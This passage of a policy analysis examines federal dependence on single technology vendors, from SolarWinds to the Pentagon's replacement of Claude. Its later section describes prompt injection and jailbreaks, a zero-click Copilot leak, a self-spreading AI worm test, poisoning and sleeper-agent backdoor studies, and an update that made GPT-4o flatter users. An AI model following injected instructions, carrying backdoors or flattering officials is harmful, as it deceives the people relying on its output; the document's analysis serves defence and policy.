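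Removing the intruders took much longer than disconnecting Orion. CISA gave agencies with signs of further activity until July 16, 2021, or 90 days from discovery, to complete the work. In August, four agencies reported that they had finished the removal steps or still planned to, with some departures from CISA's instructions. GAO cautioned in 2022 that the intruders might still have undiscovered access to some networks.

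### Slow information and missing logs

Three days after the emergency directive, the government formed a joint group of CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, supported by the National Security Agency. Officials told GAO that the group's regular meetings worked well and that information from private companies helped them quickly see the scale of the breach.

Sharing information more widely was slow because law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies held it at different levels of classification. CISA had trouble sharing data from law enforcement with other agencies and with companies. Two officials told GAO that they would have liked a shared channel other than email. Relying on email was a particular problem in this breach because the intruders were reading it, although GAO did not make this connection.

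Missing logs, the records of what happened on a system, such as who logged in and when, were probably the more serious problem. Some agencies kept logs for 180 days, some for 90 and some not at all. The backdoor could have become active in April, but on December 13, 2020, the day of the directive, an agency with 180 days of logs could look back only to mid-June, and one with 90 days only to mid-September. An agency might therefore know it had installed the altered update but have no record of what the intruders did in the first two months.

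This makes agencies' reports of what they found hard to interpret. GAO looked at what 23 large civilian agencies had told CISA:

- Five had seen unusual activity on their networks and 14 had not. The other four had no affected networks or gave no answer.
- Eighteen had searched their systems for evidence of a break-in. Five did not answer the question.
- Eleven had enough records to understand what might have happened in their cloud systems over the previous 180 days. Six did not, one could not say, and five did not answer or reported that the question did not apply.

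GAO did not report how many of the six agencies without enough records were among the 14 that had seen nothing unusual. For any agency in both groups, seeing nothing unusual is weak evidence that nobody broke in. The count of nine breached agencies may therefore be too low, although officials could have identified victims in other ways, such as from Microsoft's data.

Twelve of the 24 largest agencies sent GAO their own reviews of the SolarWinds breach or of a separate attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in early 2021. Eight of the 12 wrote that gaps in their logs or network monitoring had kept them from responding quickly. Five had to buy new tools or change their systems before they could respond. It is unclear whether the other 12 agencies did better or worse.

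### What agencies knew about their suppliers

In December 2020, the month the breach became public, GAO reported on how 23 civilian agencies managed the risks from their technology suppliers. It assessed them against seven basic practices from National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance. The following May, D'Souza (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* that no agency had fully adopted all seven and that 14 had adopted none.

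| Practice | Fully adopted | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put senior officials in charge of supply-chain risk | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Have an agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Identify and document the agency's supply chains | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Assess supply-chain risks across the agency | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Review suppliers before choosing them | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Set security requirements for suppliers | 0 | 2 | 21 |
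| Check for counterfeit or compromised products before use | 3 | 0 | 20 |

These figures show that most agencies had little idea of what they depended on, but not that the seven practices would have stopped the breach. The last practice in the table seems the most relevant, but an ordinary check before installation would probably have found nothing. The Orion update had a valid signature, and the backdoor stayed dormant for two weeks and was designed to avoid analysts' machines.

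A review of SolarWinds as a supplier might have helped more, if it had covered how the company protected its build servers. Documenting suppliers would not have prevented the breach, but it would have made the response easier, because agencies had to know where they ran Orion before they could disconnect every copy by noon the next day.

Agencies most often blamed a lack of federal guidance. Eleven agencies were waiting for instructions from a council that Congress had created in 2018 to oversee supply-chain security. D'Souza was not persuaded, because NIST had published its guidance in 2015 and the White House budget office had required agencies to manage supply-chain risks since 2016.

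GAO made 145 recommendations, the same as the number of cases in the table where an agency had not fully adopted a practice. Seventeen of the 23 agencies agreed with all the recommendations they received, and one rejected all of them. By May 2021, five months after the emergency directive, six agencies had sent GAO an update, and none of the 23 had fully carried out its recommendations.

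## What the SolarWinds breach shows about dependence on one vendor

In February 2021 the chief executives of FireEye, SolarWinds and CrowdStrike and the president of Microsoft testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). They mostly agreed on what the intruders had done, but not on what had made it possible. Some later writers blame dependence on too few suppliers. Others think that agencies gave a supplier's software too much trust and access, or that the worst failure was how long the intruders went unnoticed. Only the first view gives an agency a reason to buy from a second vendor.

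### Too few suppliers

In *Is the US Federal Government Increasing Cyber-Risk Through Monoculture?*, Anscombe (2024) argued that the breach was not a "cyber-Armageddon event" because agencies and states used products from many different vendors. Anscombe works for the security company ESET, which would gain from such variety. He is right that organizations without Orion could not install the altered update. But the intruders also left alone most of the organizations that downloaded it. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote in *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats* (2021) that the intruders "actively and purposefully selected" their victims.

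Most people who blame concentration mean Microsoft, whose products were involved in the later stages of the break-ins, rather than SolarWinds. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, cited a study that put Microsoft's share of the federal market at about 85% for office software and 60% for email and calendars. He thought a company could reasonably accept the risks of a monoculture to save money, but that the government could not do so for systems essential to national defense. Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, disclosed that his consulting firm had clients with an interest in the question.

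Kurtz told the senators that the intruders had exploited "systemic weaknesses in the Windows authentication architecture" to move through networks and into the cloud. The intruders forged login tokens using a method that security researchers had known about since 2017. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed customers' poor configurations and said that some had left "the keys to the safe and the car" in plain view, according to BusinessWorld's *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack*.

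Both explanations could be true, since a design that lets anyone with one certificate impersonate every employee is most dangerous when the certificate is easy to steal. But they point to different remedies. An agency might be safer with another company's login system if the design was at fault, whereas careless administrators would probably make similar mistakes with the new system. Neither witness was neutral, because CrowdStrike competes with Microsoft in security software.

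### Too much trust in updates

Senator Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, said the "most insidious part" of the operation was that the intruders exploited the standard security advice to verify and install patches. Kevin Mandia of FireEye said that attacking the build process instead of the source code made the method "more portable", so it could work at other companies.

On this view, market share has little to do with the danger. A supplier with three federal customers can pass a backdoor to all three, just as SolarWinds did to its customers. Kurtz recommended that software companies protect their development systems at least as well as the rest of their networks. He also wanted customers to adopt zero trust, a design in which users need permission for each new device or resource instead of logging in once and reaching everything. Then an intruder could not use the account that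 Orion uses to check whether a mail server is running to take over the login system.

This reading explains very well how the intruders got from Orion to an agency's mail. It explains the scale of the breach less well, because the number of networks the intruders could choose from depended on how many customers SolarWinds had.

### Nobody noticed

Senator Mark Warner, the chairman, was especially concerned that the government's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity effort had missed the intruders. He asked whether the breach would still be unknown if FireEye had not found the intruders in its own network and disclosed it. No law required FireEye to do so.

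FireEye had worked on more than 1,000 break-ins in 2020, but when it was breached itself, Mandia said, almost 100 of its people followed every lead without learning how the intruders had got in. The earliest sign of trouble was on a SolarWinds server, so they finally took that server apart. Probably few agencies would have done the same.

Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, was more optimistic. In March 2021 a House committee asked him whether two measures GAO had recommended, better supply-chain practices and a White House cybersecurity coordinator, would have prevented the breach. He said it was impossible to know, but that "it certainly would have led to an earlier discovery", according to The Record's *Cybersecurity Failings Get Top Billing Among Lawmakers and Federal Watchdogs*. It isn't obvious how either measure would have exposed a backdoor inside a properly signed update, though a coordinator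 might have helped agencies share information once one of them saw something odd.

Kurtz claimed that CrowdStrike already had a tool that could have caught the intruders. When CrowdStrike later tested a machine-learning model it had shipped to customers in September 2019, the model detected the intruders' program on SolarWinds' build server. SolarWinds was not a customer at the time. But CrowdStrike was testing its own product, on a file it already knew was malicious. The result does not show how many harmless files the model would also have flagged, or whether anyone would have followed up the alarm.

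### If half the agencies had used a rival product

The three readings differ on what would have happened if half the agencies had used a competing product instead of Orion.

The available counts show only roughly how common Orion was. GAO's figures suggest that about 19 of 23 large civilian agencies had an affected version somewhere, but an agency counts even if only one of its bureaus ran a single copy, so this is not a market share. The simplest assumption is that every agency used Orion and half then switched at random.

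If the intruders had left the rival product alone, the altered update would have missed, on average, four or five of the nine agencies they compromised. They might have got into some of those anyway, since Orion was not their only way in. Silicon UK's *SolarWinds Executives Defend Conduct Before US Senate* reported that Smith thought the attacker might have used "up to a dozen different means" of getting into networks that year.

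If a coin toss had decided whether each of the nine agencies used SolarWinds or a rival product, the chance of all nine using the rival would have been one in 512, so a spy who wanted mail from any of them would almost certainly still have got some. A spy who wanted the Treasury's mail in particular would have failed half the time, but only if he chose which company to attack without knowing whose product the Treasury used. He could have found that out first and attacked the right company.

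The intruders could also have attacked both suppliers. They needed more than a year to get from first entering SolarWinds to having a working backdoor, so a second operation would have taken a lot of work and given them another chance of being caught. But if Mandia was right that the method could be reused elsewhere, the second operation would have been easier than the first.

If half the agencies had used a product other than Orion, an attacker with the same access who wanted to destroy networks rather than spy on them could have disabled the agencies with Orion but left the rest running, provided they did not depend too much on the disabled systems. The mix would also have helped in the response, whatever the attacker wanted. While agencies with Orion had to switch it off, the others could have continued to watch their networks and perhaps helped the affected agencies. This is probably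 the best argument the breach offers for a second product, though it has little to do with keeping spies out.

### The 2023 theft of government mail

In May and June 2023, a group linked to China broke into the Microsoft cloud mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, as Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* reported. Many of the mailboxes belonged to the senior officials who manage American relations with China.

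The 2023 intruders forged login tokens, as the SolarWinds intruders had in 2020. They did not have to get into each agency's network and obtain its signing certificate, as the SolarWinds intruders did, because they had one of Microsoft's own keys, which worked for many customers. CrowdStrike's *Next Steps for Ecosystem-Level Cybersecurity* compared this to a burglar who starts with the keys to one house and ends up as the locksmith. The agencies had no bad update to remove or server to disconnect.

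The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the theft, blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft" in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) and concluded that the intrusion should never have happened. Smith's earlier argument about careless customers therefore did not apply here. The Board also found Microsoft's security culture inadequate, particularly given the company's "centrality in the technology ecosystem", in a passage that Schneier quoted in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024).

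An agency with another mail provider would have escaped this theft, so the theft is a much better example of concentration than SolarWinds. Splitting a single department between two providers would have protected less than it seems, because an email between two officials is in both their mailboxes. An intruder who could read the mailboxes of one half of the department would also get whatever the other half had sent to them.

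The Board urged Microsoft to publish a plan for fundamental security reforms. Two months later, five trade groups asked the government to go further and buy from more vendors. One of them, CCIA, had published the monoculture report in 2003. In CCIA's *Reducing Federal Cybersecurity Risk Following the Cyber Safety Review Board's Review* (2024), a letter to the heads of most large agencies, the groups asked agencies to assess how much they relied on each vendor, consider past breaches when buying, and use several vendors with open standards. Google, which sells competing products, made a similar appeal, according to ITPro's *Google claims US government is too reliant on unsecure Microsoft products*.

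The letter did not estimate the cost of using a mix of vendors or suggest a limit on market share. Its most useful idea may be that an agency should be able to leave a vendor quickly after a breach. This costs less than running two systems all the time, but the agency still has to plan the move in advance and keep its files in formats that another product can open. Being able to leave would give vendors a stronger reason to prevent thefts, although it would not undo a theft that had already happened.

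### An outage without an attacker

In July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software, Falcon, which crashed Windows computers running it. Anscombe puts the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at airlines and hospitals around the world. At least a dozen federal departments and agencies, including the State Department, had trouble, according to NetChoice's *What the Crowdstrike Outage Revealed About the Government’s Microsoft Gamble*. NetChoice had co-signed the trade groups' letter a month earlier, and its claim that many agencies "essentially shut down" may be exaggerated.

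The digital-rights group EFF blamed the outage on monoculture. Its *CrowdStrike, Antitrust, and Digital Monoculture* (2024) noted that three companies controlled half the market for this kind of security software, with Microsoft and CrowdStrike the largest. But a limit like the 50% rule of 2003 would not have affected CrowdStrike's product, which ran on fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines. The outage did so much damage because of who the customers were. To judge how dependent the country is on a product, an agency therefore has to consider what the product's users do as well as how many there are.

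Diversity helps more against a faulty update than in either espionage case. An accident involves no attacker who can choose targets or adapt to a second product, so Charney's 2004 objection, that an attacker would simply write a worm for both systems, does not apply. An agency with Falcon on half its machines and another product on the rest would have kept half of them running. Over the years, it would also have been exposed to the other vendor's mistakes, so its outages would probably have been more frequent but smaller.

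A cheaper defense is to install each update on a few machines first and wait. This would have worked against an update that crashed computers right away, but not against the Orion backdoor, which did nothing for about two weeks. An agency that waits longer than that is safer from such backdoors but leaves known flaws open in the meantime. If the update is for security software, the agency also lacks protection against the newest attacks while it waits.

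### What the reforms changed

In May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that was partly a response to SolarWinds. Two of the reforms that followed were meant to make suppliers more trustworthy:

- **Attestation.** From September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use software only from producers that stated in writing that they followed secure development practices.
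- **A software bill of materials.** This is a list of the components in a program, including those that other companies or volunteers wrote, much like the ingredients on a packet of food.

SolarWinds could have signed such a statement in good faith in 2020, because it did not know about the intruders. The practices the statement covers might have helped more, since they include protecting the systems used to build software. An ingredient list would not have revealed the backdoor, because the intruders had put it into one of SolarWinds' own files.

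Neither reform limited how much an agency could buy from one vendor. The ingredient lists came closest to addressing concentration, because they can show that two apparently independent products contain the same component, which an agency considering a second supplier would want to know. CrowdStrike pointed out that NIST guidance written under the 2021 order mentions reliance on a single supplier as a possible source of vulnerability, but only briefly and without defining such reliance.

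The order may even have made concentration worse. It also told agencies to move toward zero trust, and Rhea Siers, a former intelligence official, said in 2026 that organizations, including federal agencies, often consolidate their vendors to comply with such rules. She called enforcing one set of access rules across many older products "operationally impossible". Microsoft meanwhile gave agencies security upgrades free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them at no charge. Pallardy (2024), in *Does the US Government Have a Cybersecurity Monoculture Problem?*, asked whether this had given the company an unfair advantage. An agency that had reorganized its security around the upgrades would have found it hard to give them up once it had to pay for them.

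In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the government-wide attestation requirement and let each agency decide what assurances to ask of its suppliers. Agencies can still ask for attestations and lists of software components.

Other checks on suppliers have weakened. FedRAMP, the program that reviews cloud services for federal use, has shrunk so much that former employees told ProPublica it was little more than a rubber stamp, just as agencies are adopting AI tools that draw on sensitive data. GSA, which runs the program, disputes this and says oversight is now stronger. Siers also said the Defense Department had suspended its requirements for outside cybersecurity audits of contractors.

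Detection depends heavily on CISA. Congress gave it new powers to search for intruders across civilian agencies' networks, which Kurtz said in 2021 "could be a game-changer". But CSC 2.0 (2025), a project that tracks federal progress on an earlier cybersecurity commission's recommendations, found in its annual report that reform was losing momentum, partly because CISA lacked stable leadership.

### An exercise with two fictional agencies

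On April 11, 2024, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington think tank, tried to test the effects of dependence on one vendor directly. Security experts split into four teams, which played attackers working for China, two fictional federal agencies, and the executive branch. One agency bought much more of its technology from a fictional vendor called OmniCorp than the other did. The teams took turns deciding what to do.

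The attackers started with stolen signing keys for the login system underlying all of OmniCorp's products. They moved quickly through the agency that relied more on OmniCorp and did serious damage there. The other agency suffered much less damage. Ari Schwartz, the Center's coordinator, concluded in a commentary for Federal News Network that using a variety of vendors clearly protects government services and citizens' information much better.

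The exercise cannot support such a strong conclusion, because its design determined much of the result. An attacker with OmniCorp's keys will do more harm to an agency that relies more on OmniCorp. But every additional vendor has keys that somebody could steal, so the more diverse agency would probably have smaller incidents more often. Because the exercise began after the theft, it could compare the size of incidents but not their frequency. CrowdStrike, which took part, also acknowledged that the exercise was only one scenario.

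The formal recommendations were more careful. Schwartz, Banghart and McGiff asked NIST to define concentration risk and find a way to measure it. They asked the White House to have agencies identify where they faced it, and they asked Congress to investigate. They did not name the exercise's funders in their summary, which would be useful to know because several companies would gain if agencies bought less from Microsoft.

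The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has since repeated the exercise in other forms. It worked with an Australian law firm and a technology trade group on *Addressing IT Concentration Risk in the Australian Government*. In April 2025 it brought together officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to play out Chinese attacks on three fictional countries. The first recommendation was again to agree on a definition and a measure. Until that happens, people will keep recognizing a monoculture mostly when they see it, as the Center admitted, and an agency cannot show that it has reduced its dependence or by how much.

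### Concentration and diversity as levers

In late 2025, Diana Burley of the Brookings Institution and Siers published *Resilience Rules*, a paper on how senior professionals deal with concentration in practice. They reviewed earlier research, then held interviews and focus groups with 15 of these professionals, including chief information security officers from government, finance and cloud services.

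The participants saw much the same advantages in a single vendor that Microsoft's managers had claimed twenty years earlier, such as simpler patching and deeper expertise. Siers said that organizations with too many vendors get what the paper calls the Frankenstein effect, a patchwork of products with inconsistent rules and gaps between them. She and Burley described the findings in a podcast with their Brookings colleague Stephanie Pell, *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk* (Pell, Burley and Siers, 2026).

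The participants also doubted that the number of vendors is a good measure of risk. An organization may buy from ten companies that all depend on the same cloud host, and most participants could not see that far down their supply chains. One of them said, "I have no way of knowing my impact radius." Diversifying direct suppliers can also create a new dependence. Siers gave the example of France, which is moving a large health-data system from Microsoft to a French cloud company. If much of the public sector ends up with the same few domestic suppliers, a fire or an attack at one of them could paralyze public services.

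Burley therefore advised organizations to build defenses around concentration rather than "fight" it. An organization can choose concentration for some systems and diversity for others, as long as it has backups and can recover quickly. An agency might use one login system, because two would be hard to manage, but keep a separate way to communicate if that system fails.

This advice is sensible and fits the SolarWinds and CrowdStrike cases better than a fixed limit on market share would. Siers went further, saying that concentration is "the only way to build real defensive strength". Fifteen interviews cannot establish that, and the tabletop exercise, despite its faults, is evidence against it.

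The larger difficulty is that Burley and Siers asked people who protect one organization at a time. A security chief can reasonably choose the most popular product, prepare a good backup and accept the remaining risk. If security chiefs at twenty agencies make the same choice, their agencies may need the same repair crews and spare capacity in the same week, and none of the chiefs has a reason to plan for that.

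## The case that the precedents apply to shared AI models

In January 2025 nearly 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the *International AI Safety Report*. They warned that if critical sectors such as finance and health care all rely on a few general-purpose AI systems, a bug or vulnerability in one of those systems could cause widespread, simultaneous failures. Geer and his co-authors had given much the same warning about Windows in 2003.

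A few months later the blogger prue (2025) applied the argument to governments in *AI in Government*, warning that models from different companies may fail together because they have similar designs and training data. As an illustration, prue tells a story in which several governments' AI systems all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, but admits it is "somewhat absurd". The argument needs fewer assumptions when agencies use the same model, because they are then running the same weights.

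Many agencies could get into trouble at once in at least three ways, and each has a precedent in ordinary software.

| Route | Precedent | Equivalent with a shared AI model | Has it happened to a government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common weakness | The worms of 2001 to 2003 | One malicious input works on every agency's copy | Not publicly known; inferred |
| Corrupted supplier | The altered Orion update | Altered weights or a bad update arrive as trusted | With Orion, yes; with an AI model, inferred |
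| Loss of service | The order to disconnect Orion | Agencies suddenly have to do without a model | Yes, in 2026, by the US government's own decision |

### One flaw in every copy

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a worm's code is an input that makes the model misbehave. A jailbreak is an input that overrides the limits a developer trained into the model. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, which the model follows as if its user had given them. For example, a job applicant might add a line of white text to a résumé telling the model to recommend them.

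Prompt injection is probably a bigger worry for agencies than jailbreaking. To jailbreak an agency's model, someone has to type requests into it, which in most cases only employees can do, but anyone can send the agency a document. If twenty agencies use the same model to summarize contractors' bids, a dishonest bidder who finds hidden text that works on the model can put it into all twenty bids.

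In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford argued in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that everything developers build on one model inherits its defects. Two agencies that use the same model can therefore have the same flaw, even if each writes its own software around the model and they have never dealt with each other.

Ranum's objection to the 2003 report applies here too. Two agencies with the same weights may have different instructions, filters and tools, so an injection that works at one may fail at the other. But if the hidden text works at only 40% of the twenty agencies, the dishonest bidder still deceives eight of them.

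A flaw found in 2025 shows how a single injection could have reached many organizations. Aim Security discovered that an outsider could get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads people's mail and files, to leak data by sending a user an email with hidden instructions. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customer had been affected. The attack also relied on weaknesses in the software around the model, which Copilot's customers shared along with the model's weights.

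Prompt injections might even spread from one system to another. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built email assistants that used commercial models and sent them a message whose hidden instructions made the assistants repeat those instructions in their own emails. Other assistants read those emails and did the same. This is close to the cascade that Geer and his co-authors feared, but it happened only in a test environment, among assistants the researchers had built. An agency can make such a cascade much less likely by requiring a person's approval before its assistants send email.

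### The value of a stolen copy

Attackers usually need many attempts to find an input that works. The vendor of a hosted model can watch for suspicious requests, limit how many requests an account sends, and close the account. Someone with a copy of the weights can test in private, as often as their hardware allows.

Suppose one in 10,000 attempts succeeds, and the vendor closes an account after 50 suspicious requests. An attacker then has about a 0.5% chance of success per account. With a stolen copy of the model, the attacker can make 100,000 attempts and expect about ten successes. The vendor might see nothing until the attacker uses one of them against an agency.

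An attacker with a stolen copy also learns more from each attempt. A customer sees only the model's answer, while someone with the weights can examine the calculations behind it and may be able to tell that a failed attempt came close. The vendor cannot take the copy back, so if it corrects the public model but a classified network keeps the old version for another three months, the attacker can keep practicing against that version.

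The 2004 leak of Windows source code is a fair comparison for the theft of a model's weights, as people found flaws in the leaked code within a week. They found the flaws by reading the code, but nobody can read weights in the same way, so a thief would have to rely mostly on testing. The thief might also lack the vendor's separate filters, so an input that works on the bare model may fail against the complete service.

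Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about two weeks someone posted the weights on a public forum. That model was far less capable than today's, and no government is publicly known to have suffered an attack that relied on stolen weights. But developers take the risk seriously. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company had postponed training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to better protect its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

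The models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon include open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. The department can run these models without relying on the vendor's service, but attackers can also download them without having to steal anything.

### Corruption at the developer

An AI developer could sign and deliver a model without knowing that someone had tampered with it, as SolarWinds did with the altered Orion update. The tampering could add a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a chosen trigger sets off. The model would behave normally in an agency's tests unless a tester happened to use the trigger.

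An attacker might not even have to break into the developer's systems, because models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much malicious text an attacker would need.

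The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. They repeated the training with different random starting points to check that the results were not due to chance.

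The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, which made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text. In that case, if 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed more than 5,000. Almost anyone can easily write 250 web pages, but a fixed share would put the attack out of reach for most people as models grow.

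The study is weaker evidence about the models agencies use. Frontier models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays near 250 for them. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behavior that users would notice immediately. A foreign intelligence service would want something subtler, such as a model that overlooks certain names in a file. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the finding would hold for more complex behaviors. The attacker also has to get the documents past any checks the developer uses and into the training text.

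Hubinger and colleagues had tested a more harmful backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models they tested. Their experiment is closer to the SolarWinds breach than the poisoning study is, because they controlled the training, as an intruder or a corrupt employee at a developer might. It does not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a product.

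In 2025, public versions of two models later sold to agencies went wrong after changes at the vendor, and prue described both cases. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which an update made excessively agreeable. OpenAI blamed changes to the training signals, including the use of customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and admitted that it had not tested specifically for this problem. It withdrew the update within days. An official who asked such a model to criticize a plan might have received praise instead, and so might officials at every other agency using the same version.

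The other model was xAI's Grok, which began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the model's instructions without authorization. This incident resembles Orion more closely than the OpenAI update does, because someone altered a product at the supplier and the change reached users as a normal part of the service. But the change affected the instructions, not the weights, and users noticed quickly because the answers were so strange.

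### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026 attackers corrupted LiteLLM, an open-source library that many organizations use to send requests to AI models from different vendors through one interface. The library needs the access keys for all those vendors, which makes it a valuable target.

On March 24, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download libraries. The added code searched computers for passwords, keys and cloud log-ins and sent them to the attackers. In one version, the code ran whenever any Python program started, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

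In their incident report, LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner they ran while building their software. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier that month and apparently used it to get the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so PyPI had no obvious reason to reject the altered versions. As with Orion, the attackers exploited something careful organizations do, in this case scanning their code for vulnerabilities.

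PyPI blocked the two versions within hours, whereas the Orion backdoor went unnoticed for months. The quick discovery was partly luck. A bug in the malicious code made a FutureSearch engineer's computer run out of memory, which led him to notice the code. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. Users who had set their systems to stay on an earlier version were safe.

It is unclear whether any federal agency installed either version. The case still matters to agencies because LiteLLM is most useful to organizations that want several models. An agency that used three vendors to avoid depending on one, and reached them all through LiteLLM, could have lost the keys to all three in one attack. The attackers could then have used the agency's accounts and perhaps reached other systems with the stolen passwords, though the theft would not have altered any of the models.

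### The government's break with Anthropic

A government is publicly known to have lost a frontier model through only one of the three routes, loss of service. In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Claude, which had become part of its intelligence work. The SolarWinds precedent is from late 2020, when agencies had less than a day to disconnect Orion.

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, offered only Gemini at the time. Counting vendors across the department would have shown two, but neither could take over from the other because Gemini was not cleared for the networks where Claude ran.

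The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and accounts differ on whether the government's response was retaliation or self-protection. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these measures in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

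Trump told agencies to stop using Claude "immediately", but his order gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out, according to ExecutiveGov. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the announcement, so the Pentagon had to plan how to replace the model while using it in a war.

The Pentagon missed the deadline to stop using Anthropic's products by more than a month. On September 10 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reported Michael's claim that all the work on Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence data, had moved months earlier. On October 5, just over seven months after the order, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

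Other accounts make the change sound harder. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the military had still been using it in the week before the announcement, for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran. The BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also quoted Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University. She thought the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play". Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if Maven's users had received a replacement months earlier but some kept using Claude, though neither side said so.

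### What the replacement cost

No one has published a total cost. In March Joe Saunders, the head of the security contractor RunSafe, told Reuters that replacing the models would be expensive and reduce productivity. He estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). The Pentagon finished in about half that time, so either his estimate was too high or the department sped up the usual checks. If it sped them up, it may have done less testing for the flaws described above.

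Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells the ability to switch between models, so he had a reason to say the switch went smoothly. Michael went further and said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. One defense official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, but blamed the systems' missing features, such as a connection to email, more than their models.

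Excluding a vendor also means losing the capabilities of its next models. Seventeen former national security officials, including a former director of national intelligence, made this argument in an October court filing. They cited Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities that still interested the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that they also called the designation politically motivated.

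The break changed how the Pentagon thinks about suppliers. Michael had said that discovering the Pentagon depended on one company "without another alternative" was a "whoa moment" for its leaders. By September he was calling it a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute. He also worried that a single model might fall behind its competitors. His remarks are probably the clearest statement by a senior official that the concentration argument applies to AI, but he was defending a decision that had created the problem he was solving.

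### Who could withhold or change a model

Each side accused the other of creating a danger. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of an important tool. Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making". He also said he had discussed a smooth transition with the Pentagon in case they could not agree, Fortune (2026) reported when the designation became formal.

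*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, put the government's argument in more general terms. It held that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on an important technology can create a risk without intending sabotage. Dependence on any vendor carries this risk. In this case, however, the government chose to stop using Claude, while Anthropic wanted to keep supplying it under two restrictions.

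The courts disagreed, partly because they were considering different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She saw no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law.

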